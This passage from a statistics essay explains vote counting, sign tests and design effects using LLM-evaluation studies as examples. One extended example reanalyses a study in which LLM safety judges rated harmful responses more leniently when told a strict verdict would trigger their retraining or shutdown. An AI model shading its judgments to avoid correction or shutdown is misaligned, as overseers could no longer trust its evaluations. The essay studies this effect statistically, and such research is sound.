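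Larry Hedges and Ingram Olkin showed in 1980 that judging whether an effect exists by counting significant studies can go badly wrong. In Becker's summary, "more evidence can lead to poorer decisions." If every study has the same real effect and the same power, the share of significant studies approaches that power as studies accumulate. If the power is below 50% and the rule requires a majority of studies to be significant, adding studies makes the rule more likely to miss the effect.

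A reader who waits for a majority of cells to be significant is almost certain to miss a small effect in a large grid, even though more cells should make it easier to find. In the running example, every cell has the same true shift and 17% power. The chance that a majority of cells are significant is 17% with one cell, 7.7% with three, 3.7% with five, 0.5% with 11, and about 1 in 8,000 with 20.

Reading the grid one cell at a time fails because it discards most of the data. A cell with a measured shift of +3.8 points and a cell with −3.8 both count as "not significant", and 20 cells at +3 points would count as 20 results showing no effect. Testing whether more cells are significant than the 5% expected by chance sets a lower bar and helps, but it is a different test with its own conditions.

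Song and Tseng used real data to compare vote counting with other methods for finding genes whose activity differs between groups of patients or samples. One of these, Fisher's method, adds up the logarithms of the p-values, so several weak results can amount to strong evidence. In nine studies of major depression, Fisher's method found 1,124 genes and vote counting found none. In 16 diabetes studies, Fisher's method found 1,698 and vote counting again found none. In seven brain cancer studies, where single studies gave stronger signals, Fisher's method found 2,918 genes and vote counting found 328.

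These counts don't prove that Fisher's method was right, because nobody knows the true list of genes. The methods also test different hypotheses. Fisher's method tests for an effect in at least one study, so one very small p-value can be enough, while vote counting tests for an effect in most of them.

A simulation by Song and Tseng gives a fairer comparison, because they knew which genes had an effect. About 500 genes had an effect in at least six of ten studies. Vote counting found 234 genes, nearly all of them correct, so it missed more than half of the genes it was meant to find. Fisher's method found 935, but 42% of those had an effect in fewer than six studies. Combining weak evidence can therefore find far more genes, but the result supports a weaker claim.

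### Which tests belong to the same family?

Every correction depends on the number of tests, but there is no fixed rule for which tests to count. A sensible approach is to include in one family every test that would have supported the same claim if it had been significant. If a paper would have reported bias on finding it in any of nine domains, the tests for all nine belong in the same family. Correcting separately within each domain would leave up to a 37% chance of at least one false positive across the nine, if they are independent.

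Rao and Callison-Burch follow this rule for their main question, which is whether Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text, can replace LLM judges that grade answers against a rubric. They compared Jev with three LLM judges on nine human-labelled datasets and treated the 27 tests as one family. Eight differences were significant before correction, four in Jev's favor and four against it. After the Holm correction, four remained significant, two in each direction.

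The paper's other choices are easier to question. A second decision model has its own family of 27 tests, so the chance of at least one false positive across the two families could be close to 10%. That is reasonable if readers want a separate answer for each model. Another 34 tests have no correction. Of these, 21 compare the LLM judges with another way of putting the questions to Jev, which is significantly more accurate in seven tests and significantly less accurate in two. Applying Holm to those 21 p-values leaves only two of the seven wins but both losses.

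The size of a family of tests can also be unclear. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė say their tests on changed profiles cover three characteristics and 12 questionnaire scales, which makes 36 tests. But their power analysis uses a significance level of 0.000032, which corresponds to a family of more than 1,500. The minimum detectable effect is 0.50 for the larger family and would be about 0.40 for the smaller one.

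Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, used much smaller families of tests. They gave four models personas, with prompts such as "You are a migrant," and had them answer 100 multiple-choice questions in each of 18 subjects. They compared men with women, and made every pairwise comparison among four ethnic groups and among three kinds of migrant. That makes ten pairs of personas for each model and subject, or 720 McNemar tests in total, of which five were significant.

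They then applied Bonferroni within each group of personas, because they did not want to compare across groups, and two results survived. Each group has only one, three or six pairs of personas. If the correction multiplies p-values by the number of pairs, the comparison of men with women gets no correction, although the study makes it 72 times. If Bonferroni covered all 720 tests, significance on an exact McNemar test would require at least 15 answers to change, even if they all changed in the same direction.

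The number of significant results here is surprisingly low. If the personas made no difference and each test had a false-positive rate of exactly 5%, 36 of the 720 tests would be significant on average. Real effects would raise this number. Overlap between the tests would make it more variable but would not lower its average.

The likely explanation is that the tests can't reach a 5% false-positive rate, because so few answers change. Many of the accuracies are almost identical. Qwen 2.5 Plus, for example, scored 95 or 96% on geography with every persona. The exact test can't reach significance with fewer than six discordant items, so its false-positive rate in those cells is zero. With six, it needs a 6–0 split, which chance produces 2 times in 64, or 3.1% of the time. The rate is 1.6% with seven and 0.8% with eight. With nine, an 8–1 split is also significant, so the rate rises to 3.9%,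 but it stays below 5% for any number of discordant items.

The observed rate is 5/720, or 0.7%, which is consistent with cells that have only a handful of discordant items. Small discordant counts explain the low rate less well if the test was the normal-approximation version of McNemar's test, which can reach significance after four changes in the same direction. With either version, chance should produce at most 36 significant cells on average, provided the test keeps its false-positive rate at or below 5%. With 100 questions and the exact test, no shift below 6 points could have been significant, even if it was real. A reader who expects exactly 5% could miss this and mistake the shortfall for strong evidence that personas have no effect.

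In another experiment, Sorokovikova and colleagues asked models whether a user's answer was correct and varied the user's stated sex. They applied no correction for multiple comparisons, reasoning that there was only one pair to compare. But one pair still produces a separate test for each model and for both correct and incorrect answers. In every significant case, the models accepted the woman's answer more often, including when it was wrong. This shared direction is the more persuasive evidence, and a correction doesn't take it into account.

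Sometimes authors leave the wider family of tests uncorrected and say so. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, sent three models identical requests for advice under Chilean names that suggest different genders or social classes. The requests covered nine domains, and the outcomes included hedging, sentiment, sentence structure and helpfulness ratings. They controlled the false discovery rate within each comparison of word use, but not across domains, models and metrics, so they call the patterns across domains descriptive.

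That label is appropriate because about ten metrics, nine domains and three models give roughly 270 tests for social class alone, and chance would make 13 or 14 of them significant at p < 0.05. The paper concentrates on employment advice because the effects were largest there, but choosing the largest of nine domains after seeing the results favors domains where chance inflated the effects. Some of its findings are hard to explain by chance alone. GPT-4o mini was more positive towards high-status names (d = 0.48), and Qwen-2.5 was more positive towards low-status names (d = 0.37), both at p < 0.001. Chance would produce only about 0.3 such results in 270 tests. The helpfulness ratings, which differ at p < 0.05, are much weaker evidence.

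Correcting for multiple comparisons is cautious only when the claim is that something differs. In *Consistency Without Alignment*, Huynh (2026) tested whether language models choose clues in a word game better than a random chooser would. Seven models, each under three scoring rules, gave 21 cells. Eight could not be distinguished from random without a correction, and Bonferroni raised that count to 11. The stricter test therefore favors a paper arguing that many models look random. Huynh leads with the uncorrected count and warns that it doesn't show that any of those eight cells equals random choice.

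### Comparisons that never reach the table

Readers can correct only for the tests they know about. Suppose a researcher tries every combination of three judge prompts, two parsers that extract the verdict from the judge's text, and two metrics, but publishes only one of the 12 resulting versions of each cell. If the versions were independent and there were no effect, the chance that at least one was significant at the 5% level would be 46%. Real versions use the same items, so their results overlap and the chance is lower, but it is still above 5% unless the versions always agree. A Bonferroni correction for the 20 published cells doesn't account for the unpublished versions.

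A researcher can select results without being dishonest or running all 12. Someone who checks the parser after an odd result, but would not have checked it after a welcome one, is selecting. Each decision can be reasonable on its own, which is partly why it rarely appears in the paper.

These choices can matter more than a 2-point effect. Rao and Callison-Burch tested a fixed instruction that explained when Jev should count a criterion as met. It raised Jev's accuracy by 10.7 points on chemistry answers but by only 1.0 on health advice. The same instruction lowered the second decision model's accuracy on health advice by 7.6 points. A researcher who chose the prompt after seeing the results could have reported a large benefit, no benefit or considerable harm.

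Rules for missing answers have smaller effects, but they can still matter. One of the LLM judges in that study returned nothing for nine items. The analysis excluded six and, because of how the software recorded failures, counted the other three as "not met". Three items hardly matter among more than a thousand, but in a cell of 300 they amount to one percentage point, half the true shift in the running example.

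The scoring rule can determine whether a study finds a trend. Huynh scored models by the probabilities they assigned to possible answers, which favors short answers unless the researcher adjusts for length. The study's three scoring rules, one of which made no adjustment, agreed on the chosen answer only 58 to 63% of the time. Under the main rule, no model's performance showed a clear trend as items became harder along the dimension the study varied. Under the other two rules, five of the 14 trends had confidence intervals that excluded zero, all in the same direction. A paper that reported only one of those two rules could have claimed a trend, and its readers could not have known that the main rule showed no clear trend.

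Huynh avoided the problem by fixing the main rule before running any model and reporting all three. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fixed their comparisons, metrics and correction before the first query, and they name the two analyses they added later. Abeliuk and colleagues recommend choosing metrics in advance for the same reason. These practices let readers see which result was the planned test and how many alternatives there were, and researchers can still explore other prompts or metrics.

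## How does a binomial test across cells work, and what does it gain?

In the running example, only three or four of the 20 cells are significant on average, but about 17 shift in the right direction. The *sign test across cells* is based entirely on this agreement, which corrections for multiple comparisons don't use. It treats each cell as a coin toss and computes the probability that fair coins would split at least as unevenly.

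### The procedure

1. Choose the cells and, if theory predicts a direction, fix it before looking at the results. Otherwise, plan a two-sided test.
2. Compute the shift in each cell.
3. Set aside the cells whose shift is exactly zero, and call the number of remaining cells K.
4. Count the cells with a positive shift.
5. Add up the binomial probabilities, with K tosses and a chance of 1/2, of every count at least as high as the observed one. For a two-sided test, start from whichever sign is more common and double the total.

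*Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods* (McKenzie and Brennan, 2024), a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for reviews of medical trials, works through an invented review of midwife-led maternity care. Of 15 trials, 12 report which kind of care left women more satisfied, and 10 of those 12 favor midwives, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.039. The chapter also reports the share of trials that favor midwives, 83%. Its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 55 to 95%, because there are only 12 trials.

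In *Significance Tests*, the lecture with the angina example, Bland advises using two-sided tests unless there is a good reason not to, because a one-sided test misses effects in the other direction.

The calculation makes two assumptions. The first is that, without an effect, a cell is as likely to have a positive shift as a negative one. Paired verdicts normally satisfy this, because each discordant item is equally likely to go either way when the treatment has no effect. The cells can differ in size, discordant share or even metric, because the chance of a positive shift is one half in each. But if researchers kept only the responses that a judge called unsafe at baseline, random changes could only make the verdicts more lenient, and the chance would no longer be one half.

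The second assumption is that the cells are independent, so the sign in one does not change the probability of a positive sign in another. The trials in McKenzie and Brennan's example report 32 measures of satisfaction, but each trial contributes only one to the count because several answers from the same women are not independent. Cells in real grids usually share items and often a baseline, which can make an uneven split of signs far more likely than the binomial formula implies.

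### From 17% power to 92%

In the running example, a cell's measured shift has the wrong sign if it falls more than one standard error below the true shift of 2 points. This happens 16% of the time, so each cell has the right sign with probability 0.84.

Twenty fair coins give 14 or more heads 5.8% of the time and 15 or more heads 2.1% of the time, so a one-sided test at the 5% level needs at least 15 cells with the right sign. Fifteen is also enough for a two-sided test, with p = 0.041. If each cell has the right sign with probability 0.84, the test has about 92% power, compared with 17% for a single cell. The chance that at least one of the 20 cells would be significant after a Bonferroni correction was 35%.

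The 0.84 is calculated as if the shift were continuous. In practice, about 4% of the cells would have a net change of exactly zero. Excluding these cells gives a power of about 91% for a two-sided test and 95% for a one-sided test, so the approximation makes little difference.

The gain depends on the number of cells. This table uses two-sided tests at the 0.05 level.

| Independent cells | Cells with the same sign needed | Power for a true shift of 2 points |
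|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 35% |
| 10 | 9 | 51% |
| 12 | 10 | 71% |
| 20 | 15 | 92% |
| 30 | 21 | 99% |

As with five discordant items, five cells can never give a significant two-sided result, even if each cell has a million items.

Testing 20 cells together lowers the minimum detectable effect from 5.6 points to about 1.7. But if the true shift in every cell were 1 point, each cell would have the right sign 69% of the time, and the sign test would have only 38% power.

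### Counting significant cells instead

A second binomial test counts the cells that are individually significant. If there is no effect and each cell's test has a false-positive rate of exactly 5%, this count follows a binomial distribution with K trials and a success probability of 0.05. McKenzie and Brennan reject vote counting based on significance, but their objection doesn't apply to comparing the count with the 5% expected by chance. This comparison is valid, but it has low power to detect small effects spread over many cells.

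With 20 cells, chance produces three or more significant results 7.5% of the time and four or more 1.6% of the time, so the test requires at least four. With 17% power per cell, the running example reaches four about 45% of the time, half as often as the sign test detects the effect.

Part of the loss comes from ignoring direction, and part from where the test draws its line. The following table separates the two.

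| A cell counts if | Chance without an effect | Chance with a 2-point shift | Cells needed out of 20 | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided p < 0.05, either direction | 5% | 17% | 4 | 45% |
| Two-sided p < 0.05, predicted direction | 2.5% | 17% | 3 | 68% |
| One-sided p < 0.05 | 5% | 26% | 4 | 80% |
| Shift above zero | 50% | 84% | 15 | 92% |

The sign test belongs in this table because a shift above zero is the same as a one-sided p-value below 0.5. Any yes-or-no count discards information, but a cutoff at zero is in the middle of the range where shifts fall when there is no effect, so a small true shift moves many cells across it. A cutoff at 1.96 standard errors is far out in the tail, where few cells are close enough to cross, and everything from a large negative shift to +3.8 points is counted the same.

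When true shifts are much smaller than a cell's standard error, counting signs keeps 2/π, or 64%, of the information in the measured shifts, while counting one-sided results significant at the 0.05 level keeps 22%. With 20 cells, counting signs is therefore about as informative as averaging the shifts of 13 cells, and counting significant results is about as informative as averaging four or five.

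The ranking reverses when the effect is concentrated in a few cells. Suppose four of the 20 cells have a true shift of 10 points and the other 16 have none. All four will almost certainly be significant, so the count of significant cells detects the effect more than 99% of the time. The sign test detects it only about 10% of the time, because at least 11 of the 16 null cells would also have to be positive by chance. Researchers should therefore count significant cells if they expect a strong bias in a few unknown cells, and count signs if they expect a slight bias in all of them.

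The cells' true false-positive rate may also be below 5%. With 36 discordant items, the exact version of McNemar's test has a false-positive rate of about 3%, so testing the count of significant cells against 5% is too strict. In the running example, using exact tests would lower the power of the count from 45% to about 26%. The problem is probably more extreme in the persona study by Sorokovikova and colleagues, which found five significant results in 720 tests. The sign test largely avoids it because it doesn't use the cells' p-values.

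### The 72 cells of *Context Over Content*

Gupta and colleagues use a sign test as their main evidence that judges become more lenient when told what a bad grade would lead to. The three notices describing these consequences were each headed "IMPORTANT CONTEXT". The retraining notice described the evaluation as part of a safety monitoring program, the shutdown notice as a critical safety audit, and the deployment notice as a decision on wider release. Besides its verdict, the judge gave a score from 1 to 5 and a one-sentence reason.

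The aggregate test covers 72 cells, one for each combination of three judges, four response types, three notices and two datasets (HarmBench and WildGuard). The paper reports that 58 of them are in the lenient direction, with a one-sided binomial p-value below 0.001. The exact p-value is 8 × 10⁻⁸, the probability of at least 58 heads in 72 fair coin tosses, so the reported bound is correct and very conservative.

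The count is flawed because it includes cells with zero shift as well as those with a negative shift, so a cell in which the notice changed nothing counts as lenient. The test assumes that each cell has a one-half chance of being counted, which is correct under the null hypothesis only if no shift can be zero. If 10 of 72 cells have zero shift and the rest are equally likely to be positive or negative, the expected count is 41, not 36.

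The full tables show 46 negative shifts, 10 zeros and 16 positive shifts. That makes 56 cells at or below zero, two fewer than the paper states. The p-value depends heavily on how the test handles the zeros.

| How the cells are counted | Lenient cells | Cells in the test | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published count, zeros as lenient | 58 | 72 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Recount, zeros as lenient | 56 | 72 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
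| Zeros set aside | 46 | 62 | 9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Zeros counted against leniency | 46 | 72 | 0.012 |

Excluding the zeros makes the p-value about a thousand times larger than the one for the published count. It is still small, and a two-sided test would only double it. Leniency is still the more common direction, in 74% of the cells that moved. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the 62 cells are independent.

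### What should happen to the zeros?

Textbooks usually drop zero differences because, as Bland explains, they provide no information about direction. Course notes from the University of Minnesota object that this can ignore most of the data. Adding a million zeros to a dataset would not affect the p-value, even though the typical unit would then show no change. According to the notes, the test is valid only for whether increases and decreases are equally likely, while researchers usually want to know about the median.

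*On Zeroes in Sign and Signed Rank Tests* (Dey, Manjourides and Randles, 2019) illustrates the difference with the heart rates of 20 patients before and after a drug. Fifteen rose, three fell and two stayed the same. Leaving out the two unchanged patients gives a one-sided p-value of 0.004. Counting them with the decreases raises it to 0.021, and the same method would give 0.57 if there were 12 unchanged patients instead of two. Leaving out unchanged patients tests whether a change is more often a rise than a fall, while counting them with the decreases tests whether more than half of all patients would have a rise.

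According to Dey and colleagues, how to treat zeros depends on the claim the researcher wants to make. For a grid, dropping them fits the claim that an effect tends to go one way when verdicts change. Counting them as failures fits the stronger claim that most cells shift that way. The published count of 58 adds them to the successes, which fits neither claim.

Some zeros should not be in the second test. Dey and colleagues mention a trial of the AIDS drug AZT in which some patients had no detectable antigen before treatment, so their levels could not fall. Similarly, six of the ten zeros in the leniency grid come from Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts on refusals. It called none of the refusals unsafe at baseline, so it could not become more lenient, and it called none unsafe under any notice. Removing these six cells and still counting the other four zeros against leniency gives 46 out of 66, with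 p = 0.0009.

Whether a cell's shift is zero can also depend on which items have usable verdicts. In a fixed set of 150 responses, changing one verdict moves the result by 0.67 points, so shifts of −0.3 or +0.5 are impossible. DeepSeek-R1-32B has both values on overtly harmful HarmBench responses, apparently because slightly different items had usable verdicts in different conditions. The sign of such a cell may reflect which items dropped out. Computing each shift only from items with a verdict under both conditions is safer.

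### Where the lenient cells are

A single count over 72 cells hides a large difference between the two datasets. The p-values below are one-sided and calculated without the zeros, assuming independence.

| Part of the grid | Lenient | No change | Stricter | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 30 | 3 | 3 | 7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| WildGuard | 16 | 7 | 13 | 0.36 |
| Retraining notice | 19 | 3 | 2 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
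| Shutdown notice | 15 | 3 | 6 | 0.039 |
| Deployment notice | 12 | 4 | 8 | 0.25 |

Nearly all the evidence comes from HarmBench. On WildGuard, DeepSeek-V3 was more lenient in ten cells and stricter in one. But Qwen2.5-72B was more lenient in one and stricter in five, and DeepSeek-R1-32B was more lenient in five and stricter in seven. The WildGuard cells therefore don't support the paper's claim that the leniency holds across datasets.

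A one-sided test for leniency in all 72 cells does not match the predictions of Gupta and colleagues, who expected the first two notices to make judges more lenient and the deployment notice to make them stricter. Counting each cell as a success when it moved in its predicted direction gives 42 successes out of 62, with p = 0.004. Gupta and colleagues found leniency under all three notices and named the third result the deployment paradox. But the deployment row has 12 lenient cells and eight stricter ones, a split that 20 fair coin flips would often produce, so this test gives little sign of a paradox.

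The result also depends on which cells are counted. The 72 cells exclude MT-Bench, perhaps because its questions are general and "unsafe" is an odd verdict on the answers. Its 30 tabulated cells contain 13 lenient shifts, three zeros and 14 stricter shifts. Including them would give 59 lenient shifts out of 89 nonzero ones and raise the p-value from 9 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.0014. Either choice is more trustworthy if the researchers made it before they saw the shifts.

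The full tables also give smaller average shifts than the −2.2 to −3.5 points in the paper's summary. Averaging the eight shifts for each pairing of judge and notice gives nine averages, all still negative, between −0.3 and −2.6 points. Several of the published averages match the values for HarmBench alone, which may explain the discrepancy.

### The five McNemar tests

Gupta and colleagues supplement the count with McNemar tests on five cells, all of which are significant at the 0.05 level or better. Four of the cells are in the 72-cell grid, and the fifth, DeepSeek-V3 under the deployment notice, is on MT-Bench. They describe these as the five cells with the largest shifts, which isn't quite right, because the list includes Qwen2.5-72B's −6.0 on HarmBench but omits DeepSeek-R1-32B's −6.5 on WildGuard, and several MT-Bench shifts are larger still.

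The paper doesn't report the discordant items, but we can infer something about them from the p-values. Qwen2.5-72B's −6.0 is a net change of nine verdicts, with a reported p-value below 0.01. The p-value can be that low only if at most one verdict became stricter while nine or ten became more lenient. If so, almost all the changes were in one direction, which is much stronger evidence than the shift alone would suggest.

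The MT-Bench result is harder to reconcile with the tables. A shift of −12.5 points in 80 items is a net change of ten verdicts. Even if no verdict moved the other way, the two-sided p-value would be 0.002 with the exact test and 0.0016 with the normal approximation. The paper reports a value below 0.001, which would require a one-sided or mid-p test and ten changes in the same direction.

These tests can't replace the aggregate test. With 72 cells, a binomial test on the number of significant results would need at least eight to reach significance. The paper reports four, chosen for their large shifts, and doesn't show how many of the other 68 would also be significant.

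Gupta and colleagues argue, correctly in principle, that cells too small to test individually still contribute to the aggregate pattern. At 12% discordance, a cell of 150 items would have 11% power to detect a true shift of 2 points, but it would show the right sign 76% of the time. With 72 independent cells of this kind, the sign test would have more than 99% power. However, the test gives every cell the same weight, so a single changed verdict in 150 counts as much as a shift of −9.8 points.

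### When the coin flips are questions

A binomial test can also use languages, rather than cells, as its trials. *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context* (2026) does this to compare two versions of a multilingual reasoning system, one of which gets more context. For each model and dataset, the test drops tied languages and checks whether one version wins in more of the remaining languages than chance would explain. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, the version with more context won significantly on eight of ten datasets with Llama-3.1-8B and on three of ten with GPT-4o-mini. A Wilcoxon test, which also uses the sizes of the differences, found significant wins on nine and three datasets, respectively.

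*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) studies how LLMs assign responsibility and blame. Here, each toss is one question within a single setting. In one scenario, a general orders an artillery strike through a platoon leader and a soldier, and the strike injures workers inside a building. The LLM rates each person as having no, low, medium or high responsibility.

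Yu and colleagues looked for patterns in the LLM's internal activity that correspond to five considerations, such as whether the person acted intentionally. They then strengthened or weakened one pattern just before the LLM answered. According to theories of human judgment, strengthening it should raise the rating and weakening it should lower the rating.

A question is a success only if every edit tried on it moves the rating in the predicted direction, so an unchanged rating is a failure. For each combination of model, type of judgment, consideration and layer of the network, a one-sided exact binomial test checks whether more than half the questions are successes. A combination passes if p is below 0.01 in comparisons with all three baselines: the unedited model, a random edit of the same size, and an edit derived from shuffled labels. Of the 50 combinations tested at each layer, 33 passed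 at 60% of the way through the network and six passed at 20%.

The formula is the same as in the leniency grid, but the one half means something different. In the grid, it is the chance of a lenient shift when the notice has no effect. In the social-attribution study, an edit with no effect would leave nearly every rating unchanged, so the success rate would be close to zero. The researchers chose one half as a standard because they wanted the edit to work on a majority of questions. An edit that moved 40% of the ratings as predicted and none in the opposite direction would fail, although a sign test that excluded the ties would find overwhelming evidence of an effect. Yu and colleagues therefore warn that a failed test does not show that a consideration has no influence.

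Adding questions makes a test within one setting more powerful, but a significant result is evidence only about that setting. A sign test across cells can provide evidence about a tendency across judges and conditions, which no number of questions put to a single judge could do. Adding questions to each cell makes its sign more reliable, but with six cells the two-sided p-value can never fall below 0.03.

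Observations may not be independent with either unit. The scenario with the general has separate questions about three people, and a model that misreads the scenario may get all three wrong. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their p-values don't account for dependence between questions from the same scenario.

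## What if the cells are not independent?

The binomial formula assumes that the 20 cells are independent, but in most grids they are correlated. Researchers often compute several shifts from one baseline measurement, so an error in that baseline moves all of them. The judges usually rate the same items, so an unusual sample of items can move every judge's results in the same direction. The judges also resemble one another because their developers train them on similar data with similar methods.

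### One baseline behind several shifts

Suppose a researcher measures a judge's rate of some verdict once at baseline, B, and once under each of two treatments, T₁ and T₂. Let each rate have independent noise with variance σ², counting only the noise that pairing does not cancel. The shifts are T₁ − B and T₂ − B. Each has variance 2σ², and their covariance is σ², because B is the only part they have in common. The correlation between the shifts is therefore

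σ² / 2σ² = 1/2.

If B comes out 2 points too low by chance, both shifts come out 2 points too high.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare several drugs with one control group. *Designs for adding a treatment arm to an ongoing clinical trial* gives an example with 234 patients per group, in which two comparisons share 134 of their 234 controls. The correlation between the two comparisons is 0.286, half the shared fraction, and would be 1/2 if they shared all the controls. Sharing controls slightly lowers the chance of at least one false positive, from 4.94% to 4.77%, because false positives tend to occur together. The same clustering hurts a test that counts how many cells agree.

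The sign test depends on the correlation between signs, which is weaker than the correlation between shifts. If two shifts are normally distributed around a true value of zero with correlation r, their signs have a correlation of (2/π) × arcsin(r). For r = 1/2, the arcsine is π/6, so the signs have a correlation of 1/3. They agree two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time for independent signs.

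Now put four treatments on one baseline. With independent cells, the number of positive shifts would have a variance of 4 × 1/4 = 1. Correlation adds a covariance of 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 for each of the 12 ordered pairs of cells, which brings the variance to 2. The factor by which dependence inflates a variance is the *design effect*. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) takes the usual formula from a 1965 book on survey sampling by Leslie Kish:

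design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × correlation,

where m is the number of observations in a group. Here it gives 1 + 3 × 1/3 = 2.

If four treatments that share a baseline do nothing, the baseline and the treatments are five runs of the same measurement, so the baseline is equally likely to rank anywhere from lowest to highest. The number of treatments above it is therefore 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, each with probability 1/5 (ignoring exact ties). This means all four treatments look better than the baseline one time in five, compared with one time in 16 if the four comparisons were independent coin flips.

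The 20 cells of the running example could come from five judges under four conditions, with each judge's four cells sharing one baseline. In that case, the usual rule for 20 cells, which requires 15 with the same sign, gives far too many false positives.

| | Independent cells | Four cells per baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the count without an effect | 2.24 | 3.16 |
| False-positive rate if 15 of 20 is enough | 4% | 16% |
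| Cells with the same sign needed at the 0.05 level | 15 | 17 |
| Power for a true shift of 2 points at that threshold | 92% | 60% |

The correlation of 1/2 depends on the treatments differing from each other as much as they differ from the baseline. Three notices with the same heading may resemble each other more closely. If two treatments have equal discordant shares against the baseline, the correlation between their shifts is roughly

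1 − (discordant share between the treatments) / (2 × discordant share against the baseline).

With 12% for both, this gives 1/2. If the treatments disagree with each other on only 6% of items, it gives 0.75, and the design effect for four cells rises from 2 to 2.6. Any author with item-level verdicts can calculate this.

Gupta and colleagues' leniency grid has three notices for each baseline, so its design effect is about 1 + 2 × 1/3 = 1.67. Of the 62 cells that moved, 46 were lenient, which gave a one-sided p-value of 9 × 10⁻⁵ under independence. Adjusting for the shared baselines raises it to about 0.002. That is still small, but the adjustment does not account for all three judges grading the same responses.

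### Eighteen gains out of 20

Soumik ran into this problem with five judges and four strategies each. The first version of the paper reported that the strategy brought the judge's choices closer to those of humans in 18 of the 20 combinations, with p < 0.001 on a sign test. The exact two-sided p-value is 0.0004 if the combinations are independent.

All four strategies for a judge share one baseline, so the count has a standard deviation of 3.16, instead of the 2.24 it would have if the cells were independent. A count of 18 is then 2.5 standard deviations above the expected 10, instead of 3.6, and the p-value is about 0.01. The ranking argument gives nearly the same answer. Each judge's count is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4, and only 21 of the 3,125 equally likely combinations for five judges add up to 18 or more. Doubling that probability gives a p-value of 0.013.

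This still treats the five judges as independent, although they all evaluated the same 400 comparisons. A correlation of just 0.1 between the shifts of different judges would raise the p-value to about 0.04. The first version stated that the combinations share items and described the test as supportive evidence rather than a strict hypothesis test. It did not mention the shared baseline, which is the part that can be corrected without seeing the data.

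After a reviewer objected, Soumik replaced the sign test with mixed-effects logistic regressions, one per judge. Each regression uses 2,000 verdicts (400 items, each judged under the baseline and four strategies) and gives every item its own level of difficulty, called a random intercept. It estimates how much each strategy changes the chance that the judge agrees with the human choice. Five of the 20 estimates are significant, and three remain so after a Holm correction.

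The regressions are a reasonable way to test whether one strategy helps one judge. The revised paper also calls them its "primary aggregate analysis", but they produce 20 separate results and never combine the judges. They therefore don't test whether such strategies tend to help across the grid, which was the purpose of the sign test. A regression that tested this would need all five judges in one model, with a term for the average benefit of using any strategy.

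Random intercepts also leave out part of the dependence. They allow some items to be harder than others, but keep a strategy's effect, measured on the regression's scale, the same for every item. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends considering random slopes, which let the effect vary across items, when the same items appear under several conditions.

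The table draws on both versions to show how many items each strategy made worse and better, with the p-value from McNemar's test. Position swapping runs the judge twice with the answers in opposite orders and records a tie if the verdicts disagree. The combined strategy adds a scoring rubric and step-by-step reasoning.

| Judge and strategy | First version, worse / better | p | Revised version, worse / better | p |
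|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, combined | 22 / 67 | < 0.0001 | 23 / 69 | < 0.0001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, position swap | 14 / 32 | 0.012 | 16 / 19 | 0.735 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, position swap | 19 / 29 | 0.194 | 12 / 31 | 0.006 |
| Llama 3.3-70B, combined | 26 / 41 | 0.087 | 27 / 45 | 0.045 |
| GPT-4o, combined | 29 / 39 | 0.275 | 39 / 42 | 0.824 |

The overall direction was the same in the revised version, with 17 gains, two losses and one combination with no change. The one very large effect also remained, but the weaker ones changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain from position swapping fell from 4.6 points to 0.7, while two other combinations became significant.

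The pipeline changed between versions, and the verdict counts differ for nearly every judge and strategy, including the baselines, so this is not a clean replication. The human labels have exactly the same totals in both versions, so the second count almost certainly uses the same 400 items rather than a fresh sample.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's results also show that a run of positive signs can mean little. In the revised version, all four strategies beat the model's baseline on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance. But three of the four gains are below 0.01, on a baseline of 0.455. Because all three are measured against the same baseline, a baseline score 0.01 higher by chance would have reversed them all. A sign count on kappa would still treat them as three independent pieces of evidence.

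### The same items in every cell

Separate baselines would not make the cells of a typical grid independent, because the judges still see the same responses. Whether this matters depends on what "no effect" means. If an added notice does nothing, the changes in two judges' verdicts on the same response are independent random noise. But a notice might soften verdicts on some responses and harden them on others, with an average effect of zero over all the responses the researcher could have used. A sample with too many responses whose verdicts soften would make the notice appear to soften every judge's verdicts.

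Even weak dependence of this sort matters when there are many cells. Suppose the 20 cells of the running example have separate baselines but use the same 300 items, and the correlation between any two shifts is 0.1. The correlation between their signs is then only 0.064, but each cell is correlated with 19 others, so the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.064 = 2.2. The rule that requires 15 cells then gives a false positive about 18% of the time.

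The design effect is also useful for averages, where the correlation within groups is called the *intraclass correlation* (ICC) and is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when chatbots name individual people, put 120 prompts to four models five times each, for a total of 2,400 answers. The ICC among the 20 answers to a prompt was 0.258, so the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.258 = 5.9. For comparisons between kinds of prompt, the 2,400 answers are therefore equivalent to about 407 independent ones.

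The same correction would be wrong for comparing the four models. They all answered the same prompts, so differences between prompts cancel, just as differences between items do when one judge grades the same items twice. *Who Gets Named* therefore doesn't apply its design effect to those comparisons. One dataset can have several effective sample sizes, depending on the question being asked.

### 8,387 scores from 63 items

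*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether a judge's earlier verdicts in a conversation affect its next one. The study used 63 yes-or-no items, 21 each about code quality, forum comments and the healthiness of meals. Twelve models judged every item both with no history and after a history in which 90% of the verdicts were "no", 90% were "yes", or the two were evenly split. Each history had 5, 10, 20 or 50 verdicts. Every condition ran ten times, for a total of about 84,000 answers.

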